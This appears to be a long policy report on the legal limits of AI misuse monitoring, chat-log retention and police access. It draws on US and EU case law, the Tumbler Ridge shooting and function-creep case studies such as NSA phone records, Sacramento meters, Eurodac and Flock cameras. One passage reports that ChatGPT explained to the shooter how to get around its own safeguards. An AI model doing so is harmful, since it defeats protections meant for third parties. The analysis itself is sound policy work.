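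Even where a warrant is necessary, it may cover many innocent people. Police use a geofence warrant to seek the identity of everyone who was in a particular place. With the equivalent for a chatbot, they would seek every account that had asked it a particular question, such as how to make a certain poison. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was reasonable and sent that question back to the appeals court, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

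### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment normally doesn't apply to a company that searches its own logs. If the company finds evidence of a crime and gives it to the police, they may look at what the company has already found. But a company that searches on the government's behalf may count as its agent, and the search must then meet the same standard as a police search. Otherwise, a judge may exclude the evidence from trial.

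The Supreme Court has not set a test for when a company's search counts as a government search, so the appeals courts use different ones. Several ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, whether the company cooperated with the government, or whether it was doing a job that belongs to the state. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, reviews these tests and finds that a business reason usually protects the company. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had an independent business purpose for searching for child abuse images.

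AI developers that look for misuse to protect their services and reputations are probably private searchers rather than government agents. A law that ordered them to scan every prompt would make them look much more like government agents. Compute providers would find it even harder to claim a business reason for inspecting training data, because they are not publicly known to do so.

Appeals courts are split two to two on whether the police may open a file without a warrant if software flagged it and no employee looked at it. The cases involved files whose hashes matched those of known images. A classifier that flags a prompt as probable attack planning gives much less certainty about what the prompt contains, so the argument for opening it without a warrant is weaker. A developer that wants its reports to hold up in court has a reason to let a trained employee read each flagged exchange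 before reporting it, though this means that more people read private text.

### The proposed US rule on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies that would have required a new kind of oversight log. The proposal was based on two presidential orders, Donald Trump's from January 2021 on foreign hackers who rent American servers and Joe Biden's from October 2023 on AI.

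*Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes Tim Fist's analysis of the rule. The rule would have required cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and make foreign resellers do the same. A company that knew a foreign customer was training a large model that might help in cyberattacks would have had to report this within 15 days, giving the customer's name, address, payment method and network addresses, along with details of the training run. The department could also have ordered companies to cut off particular customers or all customers from a particular country.

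Fist found the definition of a dangerous model unclear and warned that a French laboratory might not want an American cloud company, often a competitor, to track what it was developing.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order behind the identity checks. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025.

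### Usage figures and encrypted data

Lu, then a Stanford law student, used the draft to work out how much a government could demand from compute providers. She argues that a government could require them to report objective figures, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long, but could not force them to open encrypted data.

| What the government demands | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
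|---|---|---|
| Hours of chip use, customer's name, payment details | Probably no protection, as with dialled numbers | Probably allowed as a plain factual disclosure |
| The provider's opinion on whether a model could help in cyberattacks | Depends on whether the provider must inspect data to form it | Courts may examine it more strictly |
| Encrypted code or training data | Probably protected | Forcing the provider to write a decryption tool is probably compelled speech |

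In her Fourth Amendment argument, Lu compares encryption to a locked container. A customer who encrypts data and keeps the key has done everything possible to hide it, even from the company that stores it. The big cloud companies also sell confidential computing, in which protected hardware hides data from the machine's operator during processing. Lu argues that a customer who pays for this has a reasonable expectation that nobody will look inside.

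Lu's second argument concerns the provider's own First Amendment rights, which protect against government orders to speak as well as censorship. Courts let the government require a business to disclose facts if they are uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. A bill or a start date meets this test, but whether a model "could" help an attacker is a matter of judgement. Lu goes further and says that a company ordered to build a way around its own encryption would have to write code that contradicts its public privacy promises. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI unlocked the phone another way, so no court settled the question.

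Critics reject both steps. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the government from working out the meaning. Lu replies that a key cannot be learned like a language and that the Supreme Court has since taken more account of technology. Some courts have also held that users lose their protection by accepting a provider's terms of service, although others, including the court in *Warshak*, were sceptical. Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt dispute the speech argument, contending that purely functional code expresses no idea, so an order to write it does not compel speech.

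Lu's argument about usage figures is safer than the one about code. It follows *Smith* closely, and *Chatrie* does little to weaken it, because a company's chip-hours do not track anyone's private life. The argument about code depends on courts treating a decryption tool as a statement of opinion, but a judge might see an order to write one as closer to an order to open a door. An order aimed at one customer and backed by a warrant would also be much easier to defend than one that weakened every customer's encryption.

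Lu acknowledges a drawback to her rule, which is that a government can learn little about how dangerous the work is from the figures it can most safely demand.

### Blanket retention in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled for more than a decade on when a government may make companies store everybody's communications metadata. Its four main rulings concern telephone and internet companies.

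| Ruling | What the Court rejected | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | An EU directive that made companies keep everyone's metadata for six months to two years | It accepted fighting serious crime as a valid aim, but not this method |
| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | National laws in Sweden and Britain requiring similar blanket retention to fight crime | Targeted retention against serious crime, with a court or independent body approving access |
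| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Permanent blanket retention under French and Belgian law | Blanket retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security; storing everyone's network addresses to fight serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Access without independent review where combining the data could expose someone's private life | Using stored network addresses to identify suspected copyright infringers, if companies keep the addresses strictly apart from other data |

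The Court has become more permissive about network addresses, which may be the only way to identify someone who commits a crime online. It has been much stricter about records that reveal whom people talk to or where they go. In 2020 it also accepted "quick freeze" orders, which authorities who suspect a serious crime use to tell a company to stop deleting particular data.

The 2020 ruling also covered software that searches everyone's metadata for suspicious patterns, similar to an AI misuse detector. The Court allowed governments to require this only while they faced a serious threat to national security that was real and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body had to be able to review the decision, and a person had to check each match before the authorities acted against anyone.

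The Court based its reasoning in these rulings on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU lawmakers on any subject and member states whenever they apply EU law. A law that made AI companies keep logs for the authorities would therefore probably have to name a serious purpose, limit the data and the storage period to what is strictly necessary for that purpose, and put an independent body in charge of access. The rulings would not automatically apply to such a law, because most of them interpret the ePrivacy Directive, which probably doesn't cover chatbots.

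The Court might uphold a duty to keep the network addresses of API accounts for a few weeks, but it would almost certainly reject a duty to keep everyone's prompts, because prompts are content. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it found that the directive did not violate the essence of the right to privacy, partly because the directive did not let anyone learn what people had said. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates that essence, and no safeguard can make such a law valid. A quick-freeze order for a suspected account would be much easier to defend, although it could not recover text that the provider had already deleted.

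### Reports to the police

US law already requires online companies that learn of apparent child sexual abuse images on their services to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Since 2024 companies must also preserve the reported material for a year. The law does not require them to look for such images. De Mello Barreto notes that this has helped it survive Fourth Amendment challenges because, as one appeals court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

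US companies can generally choose whether to report threats of violence to the authorities. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets a provider give the authorities a user's messages if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers could refer a user to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. Canada's private-sector privacy law also permits but does not require disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security.

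### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at a family home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims included the shooter's mother and half-brother.

OpenAI said its abuse detection had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities" in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. The company banned the account. Its staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the chats did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious harm. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. It also found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

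OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its test for referrals and would have reported the first account under the new one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued the company in September for failing to notify the authorities. The province filed the suit in California. It alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

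An American journalist revealed some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations and reported that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes a wider dispute between a developer's responsibility to report threats and its duty to keep users' conversations confidential.

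The case is weak evidence for longer retention, because OpenAI had the chats, its software flagged them and its staff discussed them. The failure was in the decision about whom to tell. Better links between accounts might also have helped, since the ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT.

### Should reporting be a duty?

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that an AI company knows only part of a user's history. The police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. OpenAI's staff did not know this, so a report that seemed inconclusive to them might have alarmed an officer. A company also has commercial reasons to avoid a reputation for informing on its users, and a legal duty would stop it from weighing those reasons against a stranger's safety.

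One precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. However, a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the risk, while an AI company has text from someone it has never met, and that text may be part of a novel.

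This uncertainty could harm many people because chatbots have so many users. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. Suppose that one in 100,000 writes something violent enough to trigger a mandatory report, and that one in 1,000 of those people would later attack someone. The police would receive 10,000 reports a week, and 10 of them would concern a future attacker. The other 9,990 people could face a visit from armed officers over a story, a joke or something written while upset. People who expect this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including those it might have persuaded to seek help.

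A reporting duty could also lead companies to find less misuse. De Mello Barreto warns that a company required to report only what it discovers may choose not to look, or may move to encrypted systems or models that run on users' own devices. Requiring companies to search would solve this, but it would again raise the problem of companies acting as government agents.

De Mello Barreto's alternative borrows from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep certain records and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the stored records. An AI version could limit mandatory records to attempts at catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon, require their deletion after a fixed period, and bar the police from using them for lesser crimes. Chats are far more intimate than bank transfers,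 so a court might demand stronger safeguards than the Supreme Court did in 1974.

A duty limited to catastrophic misuse would probably not have covered the Tumbler Ridge chats. A duty that did cover them could still be limited to cases where a trained employee had read the exchange and found a credible threat to kill or seriously injure people. It would not require proof that the attack was imminent, which OpenAI's staff could not show in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

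## What became of monitoring data in other fields

A law that limits the use of safety logs to cases of catastrophic misuse will work only if later governments and companies keep to it. Companies have kept AI logs for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether such a limit will last. But telephone companies, utilities, health ministries and police forces have collected other kinds of data under similar limits, and some of those limits are old enough to check whether they held.

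### Function creep and open extension

Koops defines function creep as a qualitative change in a system's "proper activity" that looks like an expansion of what it already does. The proper activity is roughly what people accept that the system is for, which may be much narrower than what it can technically do. An electricity company changes its proper activity if it starts reading meters to look for drug growers, but not if it reads more meters to send more bills. The change is also "contestable", because people who did not notice it had no chance to argue about it.

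Function creep in this sense may turn out to be justified, since the debate that Koops wants could end in approval. The word "creep" suggests slowness and stealth, and Koops complains that the literature doesn't make clear what is wrong with function creep.

An open extension differs from function creep in that the government does not hide the change. It announces the new use, gives its reasons and wins a vote in parliament, though it may still treat people unfairly. Opponents then have to win the next vote or go to court, but they don't first have to show that anything has changed, as opponents of function creep do. The two can overlap, because several small extensions may add up to a transformation that nobody debated as a whole. Koops relates function creep to such ratchet effects, in which policy moves easily in one direction and rarely back.

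Koops suggests that operators regularly assess what a system is doing, discuss any creep, and either defend the change or make it more acceptable. Kornweitz considers this too optimistic in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, and argues that creep is normal because designers build data systems to be repurposed. Even the prospect of a new use can do harm. The World Food Programme held biometric data on people receiving food aid. When it announced a partnership with the US data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would take them for American informants, although the programme said Palantir had no access to the data on recipients.

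Kornweitz is right that a company should expect pressure to reuse any large store of data. But in some systems that pressure has failed for decades, and comparing them with the systems where it succeeded could show why.

### American telephone bills

Telephone companies record the number, time and length of each call to bill customers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting these records in bulk on the president's authority. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant because analysts could find a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching the complete set. The NSA kept the records for five years.

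This reinterpretation of one word turned billing records into a means of mapping who contacted whom across the country. The public learned of it only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order to the telephone company Verizon. The case fits Koops's definition well, because from outside the companies seemed to be doing what they had always done.

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection that year and left the records with the telephone companies. With a court's approval, the NSA could still request the records of numbers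 up to two calls away from a suspect's number.

In 2018 the narrower programme had only 11 targets but collected about 434 million records, including duplicates. Some companies also sent records that the NSA had no right to receive. The agency deleted all the records it had obtained through the programme since 2015 and stopped using the programme in early 2019. The programme's legal authority expired in March 2020 because Congress did not renew it.

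In its 2020 report, PCLOB put the cost of the narrower programme at more than $100 million over three years. In that time, the NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports based on the records, and only two contained information the FBI did not already have. After one, the FBI checked a person and took no further action. The other led to a new foreign intelligence investigation.

PCLOB found that the errors recurred despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them, and pointed to the complexities of using records that companies create for business. A telephone company's records need to be accurate enough for billing, but an error that a billing department would never notice can make the same records unlawful or misleading when used as intelligence. AI logs reused for oversight could have the same problem.

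### Electricity meters in Sacramento

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity company in California, uses smart meters that measure each home's hourly consumption. State law forbids utilities from disclosing this data, with narrow exceptions, including one for police requests in an ongoing investigation.

Police wanted electricity data from the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) to find people growing cannabis indoors, which takes a lot of power. SMUD drafted a request form with "ongoing investigation" already printed on it, and police regularly used the form to request data on customers across whole ZIP codes. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose lawyers represented residents in a lawsuit, this went on for more than a decade. SMUD searched the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year for high use or suspicious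 patterns. It gave police more than 33,000 tips, about one for every 20 customers.

Heavy electricity use is weak evidence of a crime. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the residents who sued, says sheriff's deputies came to his house twice, and that on the first visit one of them pushed his wheelchair aside to get in. He says that on the second visit they told him SMUD had said he used too much electricity, and accused him of growing cannabis, which he says he has never done. The city fined property owners nearly $100 million over two years. EFF says more than 85% of the fines went to owners of Asian descent, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on.

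In *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled partly for Nguyen and one other resident. It found that SMUD had broken its duty of confidentiality by answering regular requests for data on whole ZIP codes, made on the utility's own pre-printed form, and ordered it to stop such disclosures unless there was a real investigation. The court rejected the claim that the searches violated California's constitution, along with all claims against the city and its police chief. It did not rule on discrimination. The judgment includes no fine or damages, but SMUD may have to pay the residents' legal fees.

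This is perhaps the clearest case of function creep described here. Each disclosure looked like ordinary help with an investigation, and because of the printed phrase, nobody at SMUD had to ask whether there was one. The statute eventually stopped the practice, but only after an outsider found out and sued.

### Contact tracing in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app, in March 2020 to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19. The app, and later a small token, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. Neither recorded location. Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme, promised to delete each record after 25 days. Several ministers gave assurances from mid-2020 that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, as the opposition Workers' Party (2021) reminded Parliament.

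The assurances were wrong. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021) told Parliament that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether's, for a criminal investigation under the Criminal Procedure Code. This power predated the app, but the minister responsible for the programme said he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurance. In the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), published four days after Tan's reply, the government admitted its error and promised a law.

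According to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the law let police use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. This limit applied regardless of any other law, which dealt with the problem the minister had overlooked. An official who misused the data could be fined up to S$20,000, jailed for up to two years, or both. When the pandemic ended, agencies had to stop collecting the data and delete it.

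The limit seems to have held. Shanmugam (2022), the home affairs minister, said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that the police had asked for the data only once, for a murder in May 2020, before the law existed. By 1 February 2024, the government had deleted all the personal tracing data except the data on that murder, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024). The police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. Both accounts come from the government, so they are weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

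The 2021 law narrowed the powers the police already had, although it looked like an extension of them because it contradicted the ministers' promises. By then, more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token, many of them presumably relying on a promise that no minister could keep without a change in the law. An AI company likewise cannot keep a promise to use its logs only for safety if the courts can order it to hand them over.

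### Asylum seekers' fingerprints

The European Union set up the Eurodac database in 2003 to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. If someone applied in Germany after giving fingerprints in Italy, the two sets would match. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2010), the EU's privacy watchdog, noted that the law creating the database did not provide for police access.

In 2009 the European Commission proposed giving police access to asylum seekers' fingerprints and openly described this as a change of purpose. The Supervisor found the proposal well drafted and its conditions strict, but seriously doubted whether it was legitimate. Asylum seekers were in principle not suspected of anything, the police had no similar collection of fingerprints from any other innocent group, and the Commission had not explained why they needed one from this group. The EU had also recently given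 national police forces a way to search one another's fingerprint databases, and many countries had not yet set it up.

That proposal did not pass. The Commission made another in 2012, and EDRi's *EDPS opinion on the EU database for asylum seekers* quotes the Supervisor, Peter Hustinx, objecting again: "Just because the data has already been collected, it should not be used" for a purpose that could harm people. Legislators accepted the plan anyway. According to *Transforming Eurodac from 2016 to the New Pact* (2021), from July 2015 the new law let police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search the fingerprints under specific conditions to fight terrorism and other serious crime.

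A much larger version of Eurodac began operating on 12 June 2026. The table combines the earlier rules with those in the Council of the EU's *Eurodac*.

| | 2003 | From July 2015 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints, facial images, names and copies of identity documents |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Police access | None | For terrorism and serious crime, under strict conditions | Simplified |
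| Storage for asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Storage after an irregular border crossing | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |

Eurodac also feeds into a common store of identities that links several EU systems, according to eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database. *The new Eurodac is coming into force* (2026), from the Polish data-protection authority UODO, describes the database's transformation into a broader tool for migration policy. As a safeguard, the new rules require every country to arrange a yearly independent inspection of police access, including a check of a sample of the reasons officers gave for their searches.

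Legislators approved each of these steps in public, so Eurodac is mainly a case of open extension. It also shows the risk of relying on statutes. The law originally set a clear, specific purpose, which kept the police from using the database for 12 years, until a majority of legislators decided to change it. The people in the database could not vote in those legislators' elections.

### Number plates and immigration

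Automatic plate readers photograph passing cars and record the plate, place and time. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public (2026). The company marketed the cameras mainly as a way for small towns to solve carjackings and find missing people. An agency can share its cameras with others, so an officer in one state may be able to search plates recorded in another.

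In 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed more than 4,000 searches of Flock's camera network that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible link to immigration. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, but its officers could ask local police to run searches. By August 2026, ICE had cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026).

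Several rules already prohibited some of this. Illinois forbids police to share plate data for immigration enforcement, and Flock's own policies forbade using the cameras for that purpose, according to the US magazine Reason. California bars police from sending the data out of the state. Its attorney general still had to warn 20 police departments that agencies elsewhere could search their systems, and most of the departments seemed surprised, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). Departments can evidently break a limit on sharing unintentionally if nobody checks the settings.

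Officers must enter a reason for each search, and Flock tried to restrict searches that used terms such as "immigration". A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Atlantic that officers had instead entered "investigation", "hehehe" or "LOL" (Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*). The New York privacy group S.T.O.P. found that some officers in its state had openly typed "Immigration (civil/administrative)" and that others seemed to have hidden such searches behind vague reasons. The search logs were still useful, because reporters and campaigners could not have exposed the practice without them. But officers learn to avoid filtered words, which makes the logs less informative.

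Deleting data quickly did little to prevent its reuse. Flock normally deletes license plate records after 30 days, but an officer who wants to know where a car is today needs only recent ones. The cameras also compare each plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles as the car passes, which would work even if Flock stored no plate records. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) describes a hotlist that targets immigrants for ICE.

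Some cities have dropped the cameras, and about three dozen members of Congress wrote to ICE in October 2026 to complain of a surveillance system expanding out of public view. By the end of November, the network had more than 100,000 cameras and Wilkins reported that ICE's use of it was rising. The complaint still applies because ICE gets the data through the police, although Flock points out that it is the only major company in its field without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. An ACLU analyst quoted by Reason assumes that many residents accepted the cameras to catch bank robbers and would be appalled to find them part of a national immigration system. If that is right, the new use is outside the cameras' proper activity in Koops's sense, and the towns that bought them never debated it.

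### Truck tolls in Germany

Germany has charged trucks to use its motorways since January 2005. The operator, Toll Collect, records which truck used which stretch of road and when. In 2003, before charging began, a local court ruled that investigators could obtain toll data despite a clause limiting it to toll purposes. The following year, parliament added a sentence to the toll law that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize the data under any other law.

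The ban has remained in place despite several serious crimes. For several years until 2013, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways and seriously injured a woman. Federal police could not search the toll data for trucks that had been near the shootings. Instead, they set up their own plate readers on several stretches of motorway, compared the plates with the places and times of new shootings, and arrested the driver. Interior ministers asked for access to toll data for serious crimes after a 2005 murder at a motorway service area, and again in 2013, but did not get it either time.

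Because the police were kept out of the toll database, they built their own, which recorded drivers who had nothing to do with tolls. That collection was at least temporary and aimed at a known series of crimes. Parliament has also extended the toll to more roads and smaller trucks, so the toll system records more people than it used to. The Federal Statistical Office uses anonymised toll data to publish an index of truck traffic, an early sign of how the economy is doing. This new purpose does not affect any particular driver.

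### Cockpit voice recorders

A cockpit voice recorder captures everything pilots say while they work, including private conversation. Investigators use the recordings to find the causes of accidents. Pilots accept this partly because the law restricts almost every other use. Under international aviation rules, a country may release a recording for another purpose only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. US accident investigators may publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio. In a US lawsuit, the two sides can obtain the recording only if a judge examines it in private and finds that they cannot have a fair trial without it. The US aviation regulator's rules also stop it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

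Protection for flight recordings has weakened a little. In 2015 a Scottish court ordered investigators to give prosecutors the recording from a helicopter crash that killed four people. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to disclose a recording to the parties in a lawsuit over a crash landing in Halifax. Details from the Germanwings crash of 2015 reached the press within days. But both courts decided on the facts of the particular case, and neither gave the police or employers general access to recordings.

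Older cockpit voice recorders overwrote themselves after 30 minutes and later ones after two hours, but international standards now require 25 hours of recording on new large aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, and the recorder overwrote the event because nobody stopped it in time. Congress then told the regulator to require 25-hour recorders, although pilots' unions had long objected to longer recording on privacy grounds. The debate was public, and the purpose of the recordings stayed the same. This is probably the best precedent for developers who want to keep prompts for longer, but cockpit recordings already had strong legal protection when regulators extended the time, and most AI logs lack it.

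### Five features compared

| Case | Where the limit was | Who holds the data | Detail | How long they keep it | Penalties for misuse | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone records | Statute with a vague test | Telephone companies, then the NSA | Numbers, times and lengths | 5 years at the NSA | None specific to the records | No |
| Sacramento meters | Statute with an exception for investigations | A public utility | Hourly use in each home | Unclear | None in the judgment | No, until the ruling |
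| TraceTogether | Promises, then statute | The government | Who was near whom | 25 days | Fine or prison from 2021 | Apparently, once in statute |
| Eurodac | Statute, later amended | An EU agency and member states | Fingerprints, then faces and documents | Up to 10 years | Set by each country | Until 2015 |
| Plate readers | State laws and company policy | Flock, for local police | Plate, place and time | Usually 30 days | Vary by state | No |
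| German truck toll | Statute overriding other laws | The toll operator | Routes and times | While needed for the toll | General data-protection penalties | Yes |
| Cockpit recorders | Statute and international rules | Airlines, then accident investigators | Everything said | 2 to 25 hours | Vary by country | Largely |

The wording of a statute matters more than its existence, since almost every system in the table had one, whether it succeeded or failed. The German toll law and Singapore's 2021 law both explicitly address powers in other laws, so an investigator cannot get around them by citing the criminal code. The American telephone law depended on the word "relevant" and the Californian one on "ongoing investigation", and in each case the people who wanted the data interpreted the wording broadly. Even precise wording lasts only as long as legislators want it to, as happened with Eurodac,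 but changing it there required a public vote rather than just a pre-printed form.

It also helps if the holder of the data has its own reason to refuse requests for it. Accident investigators depend on pilots' cooperation, so releasing recordings would make their work harder. SMUD had no such reason. According to EFF, the court found that SMUD and the police had "developed a relationship beyond that of utility provider and law enforcement". Flock's customers are the police departments that make the searches, so the company risks losing business if it supervises them strictly. Leaving telephone records with the phone companies after 2015 stopped bulk collection but did not prevent the companies from sending too much data.

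More detailed data has not been more prone to creep. Cockpit recordings are the most intimate data in the table and among the best protected. Plate-reader data has crept further, though it contains only a few facts that are visible from any pavement. Perhaps people insist on legal protection for data that is obviously private but not for records that look modest. If so, AI metadata is a concern, because companies often treat it as harmless.

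Deleting data quickly limits searches of old records, but it doesn't prevent monitoring of new activity. Singapore's police could never have looked back a year, and no one could retrieve most cockpit conversations because the recorder kept only two hours of audio. Short retention made little difference to ICE. Similarly, if a developer kept prompts for only 30 days, the police couldn't read last year's questions, but they could still ask the developer to watch for new ones.

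Evidence about penalties is the most limited. Singapore introduced severe penalties and saw no known misuse afterwards, but the police also made no further requests, so the rules were never tested. In Sacramento, the utility disclosed data unlawfully for more than a decade and then faced an order to stop, which would not deter many others.

How well the monitored people are organised may explain as much as any feature in the table. Pilots have unions and truck companies have trade associations that can defend a limit whenever someone challenges it. Asylum seekers, people whose cars pass a camera, and customers with high electricity bills are much harder to organise. Business customers of AI developers resemble the pilots and have already obtained concessions on data retention, but ordinary chatbot users are hard to organise, like SMUD's customers.

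Seven cases are too few to show which feature determines whether a system spreads to new uses, and these are not a fair sample. Journalists, courts and campaigners document scandals in detail, while a database that its operators use as promised and then delete rarely gets any attention, so the true share of systems that spread is probably lower than the table suggests. But the telephone programme stayed secret for years and SMUD's tips went on for more than a decade, so some systems that appear contained may have spread without being discovered. The cases are better evidence of how limits fail than of the failure rate.

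### Chatbot conversations

The record for AI is short. In September 2026 journalists reported that contractors were reading ChatGPT conversations. The news surprised many users, but OpenAI tells consumers that authorised staff and outside service providers may see their chats to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user opts out, improve its models. If the contractors were reading chats for one of those reasons, this was a disclosed use and not function creep. It would have become function creep if, for example, people hired to rate answers had started compiling reports on users for advertisers.

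The terms do not settle whether the practice was acceptable. Few people read them, and someone who knows in theory that a provider may review chats can still be shocked to learn that a stranger has read one. Makers of voice assistants faced the same reaction in 2019, when reporters found that contractors were listening to users' recordings. Apple suspended its review of Siri recordings and later restarted it only for users who had agreed to it. The public can therefore reject a disclosed use as quickly as a hidden one, and a company that relies on human review for safety would be wise to describe it prominently before the press reports on it.

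Character.AI, whose users hold long and often intimate conversations with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The conversations were among the assets a buyer might want. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and user data would transfer with it, except the accounts and data of users under 18.

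Privacy policies commonly warn that personal data may pass to a new owner in a sale or bankruptcy. If a policy forbids such a transfer, US bankruptcy law requires an independent ombudsman to advise the court before it approves the sale. If Character.AI's new owner uses the chats only to let adults continue their conversations, the purpose will stay the same, so this would be a disclosed transfer and not function creep. Using old chats to build an unrelated product or to profile users for advertising would change the purpose. The attorneys general had reason to object before the sale, because it is easier to attach conditions to data while a court still controls it than to retrieve it from a buyer. Chats that a developer stored only to detect misuse could also be sold, because creditors will try to sell anything of value, regardless of why the company kept it.

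## Monitoring prompts that the provider's staff cannot read

A developer cannot sell, leak or hand over prompts it does not have. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began building systems that search a business customer's recent prompts for misuse without letting the developer's staff read them. Software still scans the prompts, and the developer decides what the software looks for.

### From the June rule to the November beta

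Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Organisations with zero data retention now had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use the new models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept. An organisation could turn retention on for one workspace (a section of its account with separate settings) and keep zero retention in the others. If it used the models through Amazon's or Google's own services, the stored prompts stayed with that cloud company.

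Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. By default, no employee could read the prompts. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after software had flagged it, and the system recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not change. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive records of who had opened their conversations. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless software had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

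These controls protect well against a curious employee, but many customers objected to Anthropic holding the data at all. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning with secret questions, would not run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

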